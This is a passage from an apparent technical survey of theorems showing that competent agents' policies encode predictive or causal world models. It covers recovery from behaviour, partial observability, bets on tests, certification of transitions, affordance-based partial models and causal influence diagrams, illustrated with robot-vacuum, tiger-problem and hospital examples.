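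The agent's choices still carry some information about its environment. If it turns left, left must be at least as likely as right to lead to the kitchen, which rules out many possible environments. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this information for an agent that maximises a single reward. They assume that an observer initially considers all transition functions equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal. With N states and m actions, there are mᴺ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment in which one policy is optimal into one in which another is, so every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides exactly N log₂ m bits about the environment.

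The result covers agents that optimize total reward over a long future, and also an agent that considers only the next step, if it could start in any state. For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information. The transition function has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently, so this is about a fortieth of a bit for each. The policy of an agent with one reward therefore provides some information about its environment, but far too little to reconstruct it.

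### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten for each amount of training, and then had them choose between runs of successes and runs of failures. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some settings.

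| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

They also found, for each amount of training, the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, so it was about half as large for an agent that could handle goals four times as deep. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which means its worst-case failure rate was 1, and Theorem 1 provides no guarantee at that rate.

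The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit transition model from its records and used it to choose actions. The recovery algorithm had no access to this model, but the researchers knew it existed. The agents' use of models also explains why the complete failures did so little harm. An agent with a mistaken model may choose badly, but its choices still follow from that model, so the algorithm recovers the model with its mistakes. With 500 training steps, raising the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error, presumably because most of what remained was in the agent's own model.

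Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that fits this case. If an agent is competent according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the algorithm returns the agent's model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't help show that agents need one. An experiment on agents trained without an explicit model would have been a harder test.

### Are the goals a questionnaire about the environment?

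Few people would want a vacuum to get onto a rug at most seven times in ten attempts. Harwood and colleagues write that this class of goals "feels unnatural", and that succeeding at it amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Cifuentes observes that the goals in the proof depend on the world only through one probability. An agent that makes the right first move has in effect answered whether the median number of successes is at most k. The theorem then seems to assume that the agent can answer questions about its environment, and to conclude that someone could learn about the environment from the answers.

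This criticism doesn't make the proof circular. The premise is about how often the agent succeeds, and showing that success at these goals fixes every transition probability to a known accuracy takes substantial argument. Practical choices can also have the same form as the artificial ones. The maintenance robot must compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer, and enough choices of this kind would reveal a good deal about both probabilities. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would support a similar theorem. Nayebi extends recovery to average performance over a distribution of tasks and explicitly treats the decisions as bets on outcomes.

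But the criticism does show that the variety and depth of goals are not enough by themselves to imply a predictive model. In a communicating environment without time limits, a robot that moves at random will, with probability 1, achieve every goal of the form "eventually visit the kitchen, then the study, then the hall", however long the list of rooms. It is therefore optimal for infinitely many goals of every depth, yet its behaviour contains no information about the house. A fixed schedule that keeps running through every possible sequence of moves would also work, so the example doesn't depend on randomness. Cifuentes uses the same fact about random movement to extend the theorem to agents that can't see the environment's state.

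In the proof, the agent's choices are informative because it risks permanent failure. A vacuum that has turned left and got onto the rug eight times has lost, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. A deadline would also defeat the random robot. So whether Theorem 1 applies to a real agent depends on whether its goals force it to weigh one risk against another throughout its environment. Most collections of tasks that people set would do this for only some transitions.

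Communication between states matters for a similar reason. If the vacuum can go down a staircase only once, the goal of going down it ten times is impossible. Since even the best possible agent would fail, every agent does equally well, and its first move reveals nothing about what it expects. Yet irreversible steps may be the ones where knowing what an agent expects would be most useful.

### Agents that explore first

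The vacuum must commit itself with its first move, before it has driven at the rug, and every attempt after that counts as one of the ten. An agent that knew nothing about the house would have no chance to learn about it first. Theorem 1 therefore applies to agents that are already competent in a particular environment, but many people would also call an agent general if it could become competent in an unfamiliar one.

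Suppose a robot vacuum's program tries every action in every state a thousand times, records the results and only then starts to plan. The policy it starts with is the same in every house and contains no model of this one. After exploring, it would be competent at goals of moderate depth, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its policy and records together. The agent's state would then include a world model, stored in its memory.

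An explorer can store less if it learns its goal before it explores. Told that k is 7, a second vacuum could practise on the rug until it was confident whether to turn left or right, store that one answer and forget everything else. If its judges ignored the practice, it would do well on every question in the proof while never storing more than a running tally and one answer. An observer who asked it all the questions could still work out that the probability was about 0.7, but only because the vacuum would practise on the rug again for each question. The information would therefore come from the rug, much as Brooks thought it should.

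Richens and colleagues recognise that an agent will need to do some learning during a task where nobody can learn beforehand how the environment works. They suggest an animal might have to solve such tasks without practice because a failed attempt could kill it. The requirement to commit at once is reasonable in that case, but it doesn't apply to everything one might call a general agent.

### Does the policy contain the model?

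For agents that do meet the conditions, Richens and colleagues write that learning the policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. They have a good argument for this. The same algorithm works for every competent agent in every environment of the permitted kind, and it takes only the policy as input. A probe that a researcher fits to a network's activations may have picked up the facts during fitting. The recovery algorithm knows how to calculate binomial probabilities, but nothing about rugs, so the number 0.7 must have come from the policy. (The observer does have to know which states and actions to ask about, since the goals name them.)

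It is harder to say whether information about the dynamics amounts to a model. Imagine two vacuums that give the same answers to all the ten-attempt questions. The first stores the probability 0.7 and calculates the chance of each option. The second stores the entry "rug: 7" and turns left whenever k is at least 7. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the second vacuum would need 2,000 such entries, one for each combination of state, action and outcome. The algorithm returns the same transition function for both vacuums.

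The second vacuum is like the earlier one whose code read "cross if d is at least 6". Its entries contain information about the dynamics, but it can't use them to predict anything or plan a route.

Like the good regulator results that Harwood discusses, Theorem 1 is only about behaviour, so it can't be used to distinguish the two vacuums. More generally, a programmer can rewrite the code of an agent with a separate model and planner so that the two are thoroughly mixed together, without changing the agent's actions. The forum post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* points out that having an internal world model and a search process is a property of a system's structure, not its behaviour. When the post appeared, nobody had proved that successful behaviour makes such a structure likely.

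Limited memory is the best reason to expect more than a list. The 2,000 entries are enough for the questions in the proof, but Theorem 1 applies to agents competent at every composite goal up to some depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). No physical agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles them all must compute its answers from much less stored information, and a transition model with a planner is an obvious way to do that.

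Another forum post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, makes a related argument about lookup tables. An agent with limited memory can store good responses to some situations and use the nearest one when it meets a new situation. This stops working if new situations are usually too different from the stored ones, so training should favour agents that work out what situation they are in. The argument is informal and depends on similar situations usually calling for similar actions. The model it arrives at estimates the environment's present state, not its dynamics. The argument makes stored models more plausible in complicated environments, but recovering a model from an agent still doesn't prove that the agent stores one.

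Even if a competent agent stores its model, the model may be in its fixed rules rather than its agent state, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' agent. While the vacuum pursues the ten-attempt goal, it has to track only the goal, the number of attempts and the number of successes. Richens and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently capable network must encode a world model in its activations, because the policy is a function of the activations. But the activations at one moment have to determine only one action for one goal. The observer recovers the transition function by comparing the network's actions for many goals, and those actions may have only the network's weights in common.

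Richens and colleagues claim less in their paper than its title suggests. They write that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also decline to make deeper claims about what the agent knows.

### The case against a model-free route

*Model-free* training adjusts a policy directly by trial and error, without learning a separate transition model. It appeals to developers partly because accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn. Richens and colleagues argue that there is "no model-free path to general agents", because any policy that is general enough already determines such a model. In their view, developers might as well learn the model explicitly, since they could then plan with it, inspect it, and probably train the agent on less data.

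The first part of this argument follows from Theorem 1. If the available evidence is not enough to determine some transition probability near one half to within 0.1, then no method of training a deterministic agent on that evidence can guarantee that the agent will do at least half as well as possible on every goal of depth 101, because anyone could then use the agent's policy to calculate the probability to within 0.1. This applies even to methods that don't use an explicit model.

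The theorem doesn't settle whether developers should build explicit models. It restricts what information a finished agent's policy contains, but not how the agent acquired it, and model-free training may be a more efficient way to acquire it. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that handles most of what its users ask for but would choose poorly on goals that depend on transitions they don't care about. Richens and colleagues accept that deliberate planning isn't always necessary or desirable, and that people often generalise with quick rules of thumb.

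They also hope that recovered models could make capable agents safer by letting people check an agent's plans in environments that people don't understand. They prefer to assume that an agent is competent rather than that it has a world model, because competence can be measured. But competence at these particular goals is hard to measure. To confirm that the vacuum does well at the ten-attempt goals, a tester would have to watch it drive at the rug many times, and could instead just count how often it got on. Testing the comparisons between long runs is hopeless, since even a perfect agent would get onto the rug 100 times in a row only about three times in 10¹⁶ tries. The method would be most useful when testers have another reason to trust the agent's competence, such as a good record on related tasks, and the recovered model would then be only as reliable as that reason.

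## Agents that see or know only part of their world

The recovery theorem for agents with many goals assumes that the agent always sees the environment's current state and is competent at every goal up to some depth. Few agents meet either condition. A robot vacuum can't see behind the sofa, and it may have learned much more about the kitchen than about the cellar.

### How hidden states break the proof

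In the fully observed proof, each of the agent's choices depends on a single transition probability. The vacuum at the edge of the rug knew which rug it faced, so its first turn depended only on how often it got onto that rug. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be at either of two rugs that look alike, and that it gets onto one 90% of the time and the other 50%. If its goal depends on a single attempt, its choice reflects the average, 70%, and it would choose the same way in a house with one rug that it gets onto 70% of the time. As Nayebi puts it, the chance of success becomes a mixture over all the hidden states that fit what the agent has observed.

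A longer goal, one that requires two successes, could reveal the difference in this case, because the vacuum gets onto its rug twice in a row 53% of the time in the first house and 49% in the second. But some differences never show, however long the goal. Suppose two machines each have a button and a lamp that lights up red or green with equal probability at each press. The first picks the colour at the moment of the press, while the second picks each colour one press in advance and stores it. The second machine has two hidden states and a transition rule between them, and the first has one state, yet any sequence of colours is as likely from one machine as from the other. An agent that sees only the lamp has no reason to treat them differently, so nobody could work out from its behaviour which machine it was using.

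### Bets on tests

Nayebi therefore looks for a predictive world model rather than the hidden dynamics. The basic unit is a test, as with predictive states, but several observation sequences can count as success. Nayebi turns each test into a bet. After some history, the agent reports "yes" or "no", the environment runs the test's actions, and the agent wins if its report was right. The report does not affect the environment.

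Let p be the probability that the test succeeds after that history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and ½. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible result, is therefore

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

In the tiger problem, after one growl from the left, the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745, so m is 0.245. An agent that bets the next growl will come from the right wins 25.5% of the time instead of 74.5%, and its regret is 0.66. Before any growls, m is zero and neither bet is better.

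Low regret therefore requires the agent to bet correctly most of the time when the margin is large. Let q be the share of cases in which the margin is at least γ. Nayebi proves that in those cases the average probability of a wrong bet is at most the agent's average regret divided by 4qγ/(1 + 2γ). If γ is 0.3, half the cases have at least that margin, and the average regret is 0.03, the agent bets wrongly in at most 8% of that half.

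This theorem uses average regret, so the guarantee can still be useful when an agent fails badly at a few bets. It also covers agents that randomise. But the theorem is informative only if the tests include some bets where "yes" is clearly right and some where "no" is clearly right. If "yes" were nearly always right, an agent could do well by always saying "yes", much as a regulator can do well by always giving the same response.

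However, the theorem's conclusion is close to its premise, since an agent with a good record of predictions can be expected to predict well when the answer is clear. The original recovery theorem required the agent to pursue goals, but here the environment runs the actions and the agent only has to predict. Nayebi argues that the report is a harmless device, since any agent can privately commit to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. That fairly describes tasks where the choice of plan depends on a forecast, but Herbert, the can-collecting robot, never had to make such a choice.

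### Getting the probabilities

Even perfect yes-or-no bets may not reveal how likely the agent thinks an event is. Nayebi's counterexample is an environment with four hidden states. It works like a display that starts blank and then shows either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever the agent does. Suppose 0 has probability 0.6 in one version and 0.9 in another. The best bet on any test is "yes" if an unbroken run of 0s would count as success, and "no" otherwise. An agent needs to know only that 0 is more likely than 1, so it makes the same bets in both versions. But the predictive states differ, because one includes the probability 0.6 where the other has 0.9.

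Varying the odds solves this problem. The agent chooses between betting that the test will succeed and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the test has probability 0.72 and an observer offers ten tickets in turn, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent bets on the test when offered each of the first seven tickets and takes each of the last three, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The varying penalty in Wentworth's version of the tiger problem had a similar effect.

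With K evenly spaced tickets, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of the estimates is at most

2 · (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

If the agent is perfect and the observer offers one ticket, the bound allows an error of 0.5, so the observer learns only whether the probability is above or below one half. With ten tickets, it allows a typical error of 0.05. More tickets reduce only the second term, so if the average regret is 0.01, the bound allows a typical error of 0.14 however many tickets the observer offers.

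The observer has to repeat this for every history and every test. Nayebi also gives a shortcut for environments where a linear predictive state representation with a finite set of tests is enough. In the tiger problem, the observer estimates the probabilities of "listen, hear left" and "listen, hear right" after two different histories, then does the same for these tests preceded by one more action and observation. With three actions and two possible observations, that makes 28 probabilities. The observer can calculate the whole update rule from these. Under this rule, for example, the probability of hearing two growls from the left in a row is 0.8725 times the present probability of hearing left, minus 0.1275 times that of hearing right.

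The result is a complete predictive model in which no tiger appears. But the guarantee holds only if the agent performs very well. If the two histories are "two growls from the left" and "two growls from the right", its average regret must be below about 0.002. Nayebi expects this method to suit restricted settings where the agent can start over, and the ticket-by-ticket method to suit open-ended ones.

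### What memory has to keep apart

These results are about recovery from behaviour. Nayebi's memory theorem is about what the agent stores.

In one history of the tiger problem, the agent hears two growls from the left. In another, it hears three from the right and then one from the left. Both end with a growl from the left, but the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.83 after the first history and 0.17 after the second. An agent that remembers only the latest growl is in the same state after both, so it has to bet the same way on the next one.

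More generally, suppose a test has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another. If the agent's memory merges the two histories, the agent says "yes" with the same probability x after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − x after the first and x after the second, an average of ½ for any x. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2.

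Take a margin of γ = 0.3, so that the test is at least 80% likely after one history and at most 20% likely after the other. Then

c(0.3) = 4 × 0.3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the probabilities are exactly 80% and 20%, an agent that always says "yes" has no regret after the first history and a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 after the second, an average of 0.375. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.375 after each. Suppose each sampled case consists of two histories and a test, and that in 10% of cases the histories call for opposite bets with this margin but the agent's memory merges them. The agent's average regret over all cases is then at least 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.0375. An agent with lower average regret must merge fewer such pairs.

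This result lets us infer something about the agent's internals from its performance, which the recovery theorems don't. It applies to any kind of memory, whether or not the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. It shows that some memories smaller than a belief state are not enough for a given set of bets, whereas the classical results showed only that a belief state is enough.

Nayebi calls the required memory "belief-like", but it may contain much less than a belief. To bet on the next growl, the agent needs to know only which side has produced more growls. To keep that information up to date, it also needs the exact size of the lead. If it stored a left lead of one and a left lead of three as the same state, it couldn't tell which side was ahead after two growls from the right. But the size of the lead contains no probabilities. The agent also doesn't need a record of what opening a door does,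 unless some of the bets depend on it.

As in Wentworth's result, a full recording of the growls would also be enough unless the memory has to be minimal. Nayebi requires minimal memory in a further result. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and their memories make no distinctions beyond those the clear bets require, then their memories correspond one-to-one.

### Goals about states the agent can't see

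Cifuentes instead keeps the original goals, which refer to the environment's real states, but removes the agent's view of those states. A vacuum whose sensors have all failed, for example, can't tell when it is at the edge of the rug. An observer offers it the earlier choice between turning left, with the goal of succeeding at most k times in ten attempts at the rug, and turning right, with the goal of succeeding more than k times. If the vacuum then moves at random, it will eventually make ten attempts. Each will succeed with probability 0.7 whatever the vacuum observes, so moving at random is an optimal way to continue after the first turn. The best first turn still depends on the 0.7, so the observer can recover that number as before, provided the agent's failure rate is below one half.

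Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, since the vacuum can achieve the goal without knowing that it has. The argument also depends on having no time limit, because a penalty for delay could make random movement a bad choice. The conclusion could fail altogether if the goals referred to observations instead of real states. If every state looked the same, all policies would do equally well at such goals, and an optimal agent would need to know nothing about the dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover from an agent with such goals.

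The sensorless vacuum shows that a transition model differs from a belief state. Its policy determines the transition probabilities, but its agent state needs no information about where it is. The agent in Nayebi's memory theorem, by contrast, must keep evidence about its present situation but may have no transition model.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that an observer can restart the environment. The observer needs to probe the agent many times after the same history, which may never recur in a single long run. With resets, the observer can wait for the history to recur, but the wait may be long. In the tiger problem, a particular sequence of ten growls with six from the left occurs about once in 10,000 tries. Two growls from the left lead to the same belief state and occur 37% of the time. Goyal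 and Yadav therefore accept any history that leads to a belief state close enough to the target. They find that this adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially, although the observer needs a way to judge which histories are close enough.

| Result | Performance required | Other main condition | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, yes-or-no bets | Low average regret | Clear bets on both sides | Which outcome is more likely, in most clear cases |
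| Nayebi, lottery bets | Low average regret | Many lotteries for each test | Approximate probabilities of the tests |
| Cifuentes | Failure rate below one half on every goal up to some depth | Goals that name hidden states, with no time limit | Approximate transition probabilities between hidden states |
| Goyal and Yadav | Optimal on a rich class of goals | Episodes that can restart | A predictive model of observations |

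Only Cifuentes can recover the hidden dynamics, because the goals refer to the hidden states. Anyone training or testing an agent on those goals would need to see these states, which the agent can't. With the two lamp machines, for example, a goal that mentioned the stored colour could make a difference between the machines matter to the agent, but only an engineer with the case open could check whether the agent had achieved the goal.

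### Competence in pieces

An agent that sees everything may still know only part of its world. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that requiring such agents to be competent at every goal is too strict, because a few bad transitions can ruin the guarantee for the other transitions.

They first prove an impossibility result for deterministic agents without memory, whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal at even one goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a deeper goal at which the agent does worse than that rate allows. The proof constructs the deeper goal by repeating the original one. Suppose a vacuum reaches a certain room 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the goal is to do this seven times, returning to the start each time, the vacuum succeeds at most 48% as often as the best agent,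 since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With 44 repetitions, it succeeds less than 1% as often. The proof assumes that the agent pursues each repetition as it would the single goal, so it doesn't cover an agent that remembers earlier attempts and improves with practice.

This is consistent with the original recovery theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth. It does give less reason to expect that greater depth will make up for a high failure rate. Greater depth helps if the failure rate stays the same as goals get deeper, but if errors compound, as they do for this vacuum, the theorem's bound eventually gets looser.

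Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. The vacuum can turn left and then get onto the rug exactly r times in n attempts, or turn right and get onto it exactly r + 1 times. The second option is more likely to succeed if the probability of getting onto the rug is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). With a probability of 0.7 and ten attempts, an optimal vacuum turns right until r reaches 7 and then turns left. The estimate is 7.5/11, or 0.68. For an agent with a failure rate δ below one half on these goals, the error is at most

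|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For an optimal agent and ten attempts, this is 0.045, while the original bound for ten attempts was 0.145.

In a test at n = 100 with a failure rate of 0.01, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the original theorem. The two figures aren't quite comparable. According to their detailed results, 5.31 is the distance between the original bound and the actual error, and the equivalent distance for their own bound is 0.35. They also put the same n into both formulas, although n is the number of attempts in theirs and the depth of the goals in the original. Goals with 100 attempts have a depth of 201, at which the original bound would be about 4 percentage points, still much looser than the new one.

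The drawback is that whoever certifies a transition must already know its true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The procedure works out what range of probabilities would justify the agent's choices, and issues a certificate only if the true value lies in that range. It therefore can't teach anyone about an unfamiliar environment, though the paper that introduced the original theorem suggested recovered models might. A tester can still use it to find out which parts of a familiar environment an agent understands. But it examines only the agent's first moves, so an agent could pass by choosing the right option and then carry it out badly.

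Lu and colleagues also prove that outside knowledge of this kind is needed. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer who assumes it is competent can construct a false model of the environment in which its behaviour looks good enough. Suppose a vacuum always takes the long way round a rug it could easily cross. An observer might conclude that it expects to slip, when it has the right probability of slipping but plans badly. The theorem gives a minimum error for at least one transition in the false model, but this can be small. For example, the minimum is about 0.02 if the best agent succeeds 90% of the time, this one falls short by half, the observer assumes a failure rate of 0.1 and the goals have a depth of 10.

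In the main experiment, ten agents each learned a transition model from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a failure rate of 0.01, 26% of the tested transitions passed with n = 25 and 7.3% passed with n = 100. At a failure rate of 0.1, 46% passed with n = 25 and 29% with n = 100. The average error of the estimates fell as n grew for the certified transitions but stayed high for the others.

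In a second experiment, an agent in a maze of 25 by 25 cells learned a model from 30,000 random steps and used it to plan shortest paths. Lu and colleagues then placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the shortest route. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it walked into walls and often got stuck in loops.

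The maze shows that certification can predict where an agent will succeed, but it is a limited test. The researchers used the certificates to choose the two pairs of locations, and a simple count of the agent's visits to each cell might have distinguished them as well. Here too, every agent had an explicit model from the start, so the experiment can't show that a successful agent needs one. In an Atari-based environment, at a failure rate of 0.01, the reported average error rises from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100, where the theorem puts the error for any certified transition below 0.008. Either those averages include uncertified transitions or the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

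### Models of the actions that work

Certification tests an agent to find which parts of a world it knows. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the relevant part in advance, using the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something a situation allows an agent to do. Each action comes with an intent, a description of what should happen when the agent takes it. A state affords the action if the real outcome is close enough to the intent. For example, a state affords picking up a block if the block is next to the robot's hand, but not if it is across the room, because the hand would close on air.

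Their theorem shows that if an agent is good at sequences of afforded actions, its policy encodes a *partial* world model. This model gives the probable results of afforded actions but may be wrong or empty for all others. Suppose the agent handles tasks up to depth 100, and its chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible on more than 95% of them. The theorem then implies that the recovered probability of a given outcome is within about 0.105 of the true value in at least 97% of cases.

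This guarantee allows for occasional failures, but it assumes that the agent's failures at different tasks are independent, which is doubtful. A robot that overestimates its grip on wet blocks will probably make the same mistake in every task that involves them, and an observer who averaged over many such tasks would be very confident in the same wrong estimate.

Khetarpal and colleagues also explain why an agent might be better off with a partial model. If a task takes five steps and there are 20 possible actions at each step, a random search needs about 3.2 million tries on average to find the one sequence that works. If only four actions are worth considering at each step, it needs about 1,000. The restricted search can never succeed if it excludes a necessary action, so they give a version that occasionally tries the excluded actions. For a five-step task, this version needs at most about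 35 times as many tries as the best mixture of restricted and unrestricted search.

They tested the idea with a simulated robot arm that had to push blocks together. An unrestricted planner used a large language model to predict the results of any action, while a restricted planner used it only for actions the model had first listed as possible. With three blocks, the unrestricted planner never completed the task within ten steps, while the restricted one took five steps on average. With five blocks, the restricted planner earned about twice as much reward. The averages come from only four runs, and the researchers' prompts specified when a block counts as movable. The experiment therefore supports partial models as a design choice, but doesn't test whether a competent agent must contain one.

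### Only what the tasks test

Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The proofs define competence differently, but this limit applies to all of them. Yes-or-no bets require an agent to know only which side is more likely, lottery bets also require it to know the probability, and tasks made up of afforded actions don't require it to know anything about other actions.

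*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) establishes the same limit using ordinary rewards instead of bets. Suppose a delivery robot works in one of two buildings without being told which. The lift opens onto an identical lobby in both, but the post room is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Turning the correct way is worth 10 more than turning the wrong way. If the robot always reaches the lobby and its expected reward in each building is within 1 of the best possible, then, ignoring discounting, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time in either. Its memory on reaching the lobby must therefore usually differ between the buildings. The distributions of memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

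"Best possible" means the best that an agent could do if it knew which building it was in. If nothing on the way to the lobby revealed this, no robot could meet the standard in both buildings, so the theorem applies only where the evidence arrives in time. If a third building had different floors and doors but required the same turns as the first, the robot's memory would not have to distinguish the two.

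Yamin and colleagues have to add further goals to get from memory to a transition model. The values of these goals equal the expected results of single actions, and the agent's memory is assumed to be good enough to predict them. With these additions, they prove that a decoder could approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the memory. A robot that only delivers parcels has no such goals, and its memory may contain nothing about the building except which way to turn at the lobby.

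## When a predictive model must also be a causal one

Whether an agent needs a causal model depends on which outside changes it has to handle. A robot vacuum might predict crumbs from the kitchen light, based on accurate records from a house where people turn on the light to cook. The predictions will usually be right while that pattern holds, so an agent that only acts under those conditions can rely on a predictive model. But the vacuum will wrongly predict crumbs when a visitor turns on the light and leaves without cooking.

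### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Suppose a hospital tests all its patients for a marker in the blood. Let X be 1 if the marker is high and Y be 1 if the patient has a certain illness. Half the patients have a high marker, half are ill, and X and Y agree in 80% of cases. So 40% of patients are ill with a high marker, 40% are well with a low one, 10% are ill with a low one, and 10% are well with a high one.

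A structural causal model explains such data with equations. As *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines it, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own, the noise terms are independent, and the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop. Two such models fit the hospital's data perfectly:

Model A: X = U₁, Y = X ⊕ U₂

Model B: Y = U₁, X = Y ⊕ U₂

U₁ is a fair coin toss, U₂ is 1 with probability 0.2, and ⊕ U₂ means "flipped if U₂ is 1". In model A the marker influences the illness, and in model B the illness influences the marker.

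The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, divides questions into three levels. Questions of *association* concern how likely one thing is given another. For example, in both models, a patient with a high marker is ill with probability 0.8.

Questions of *intervention* concern what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(X = 1) for replacing the equation for X with X = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. Suppose a food supplement raises everyone's marker. In model A, Y becomes 1 ⊕ U₂, so 80% of patients will be ill. In model B, Y is still U₁, so 50% will be ill. Both models give every possible set of records from the hospital the same probability, so more records can't show which model is right, and the effect of the supplement is not identifiable from them.

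A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a particular case. For example, would an ill patient with a high marker still have been ill if her marker had been low? In model A, her U₂ must be 0, since X and Y agree. Keeping that value and setting X to 0 gives Y = 0, so she would have been well. In model B, she would still have been ill.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. It states that for almost all structural causal models, the probabilities of observations do not determine the answers to all interventional questions, and the answers to all interventional questions do not determine the answers to all counterfactual ones. The missing information has to come from an experiment or an assumption about the causes.

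Much work on interventions uses a simpler object, the causal Bayesian network, which has a table of probabilities for each variable instead of an equation. After do(x), the probability of any outcome v consistent with x is

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ)

where the product covers only the variables that nobody has set. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) places such networks at the level of intervention, while structural causal models also reach the counterfactual level.

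### Reading causes from changes of decision

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that for a large class of decisions, an agent that keeps making good decisions after interventions must have learned a causal model. They describe a decision with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network plus a decision node that the agent controls and a utility node that scores the result.

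One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment with known effects. In the hospital above, the doctor would see the marker and decide whether to treat, with a utility of 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a well one alone, and 0 otherwise. On the ordinary ward, the best policy under either model is to treat patients with high markers, which is right 80% of the time. So an observer who watches the doctor only on that ward can't tell which model the doctor has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the general problem of predicting what an agent might do in changed surroundings when its behaviour only partly identifies its causal model.

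Richens and Everitt's observer can also see what the doctor would do after *local interventions*. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as "set it to 1" or "reverse it". These rules can be stated without assuming a particular causal structure. Local interventions can also be mixed, with each applied to a fixed share of cases.

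Suppose everyone on a new ward has taken the supplement, and a random share of them have also had a vaccine that fully prevents the illness. The doctor knows the share but not who is in it. Let q be the unvaccinated share and p the probability that an unvaccinated patient is ill, which is 0.8 in model A and 0.5 in model B. A fraction qp of all patients is ill, and treating everyone is best if qp is above one half. If a quarter of patients are vaccinated, 60% are ill in model A and 37.5% in model B, so the doctor should treat everyone under model A but not under model B.

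An observer who doesn't know p can find it by varying q until the doctor switches, which happens at q = 1/(2p). If the doctor switches at 0.625, p is 0.8. In model B the doctor treats nobody as long as anyone is vaccinated, so p is at most 0.5. A similar test with an infection in place of the vaccine shows that p is also at least 0.5. The observer then repeats the procedure with a drug that lowers everyone's marker, and finds that 20% would be ill in model A and 50% in model B, so the marker affects the illness only in model A. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a case of the same form, where a switch at 5/7 implies a probability of 0.7.

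Another test also reveals the arrow in model B. In this test, nobody takes the supplement, a random share r of patients catch the illness, and everyone else is vaccinated. If a patient's marker is high, the doctor in model B should treat when 0.8r exceeds 0.2(1 − r), which means when r is above 0.2. In model A, the illness doesn't affect the marker, so a high marker is no evidence of illness and the doctor should treat only when r is above 0.5.

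In a larger diagram, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. To check whether one variable directly causes another, the observer intervenes to hold the other variables fixed, changes the candidate cause and checks whether the recovered probability changes. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition as an induction: an agent that can control the utility despite disturbances must account for whatever influences it, then for whatever influences those influences, and so on.

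Richens and Everitt prove that an optimal agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, both its arrows and its probabilities. The network can include relations between variables that the agent never observes, even though the agent makes only a single decision.

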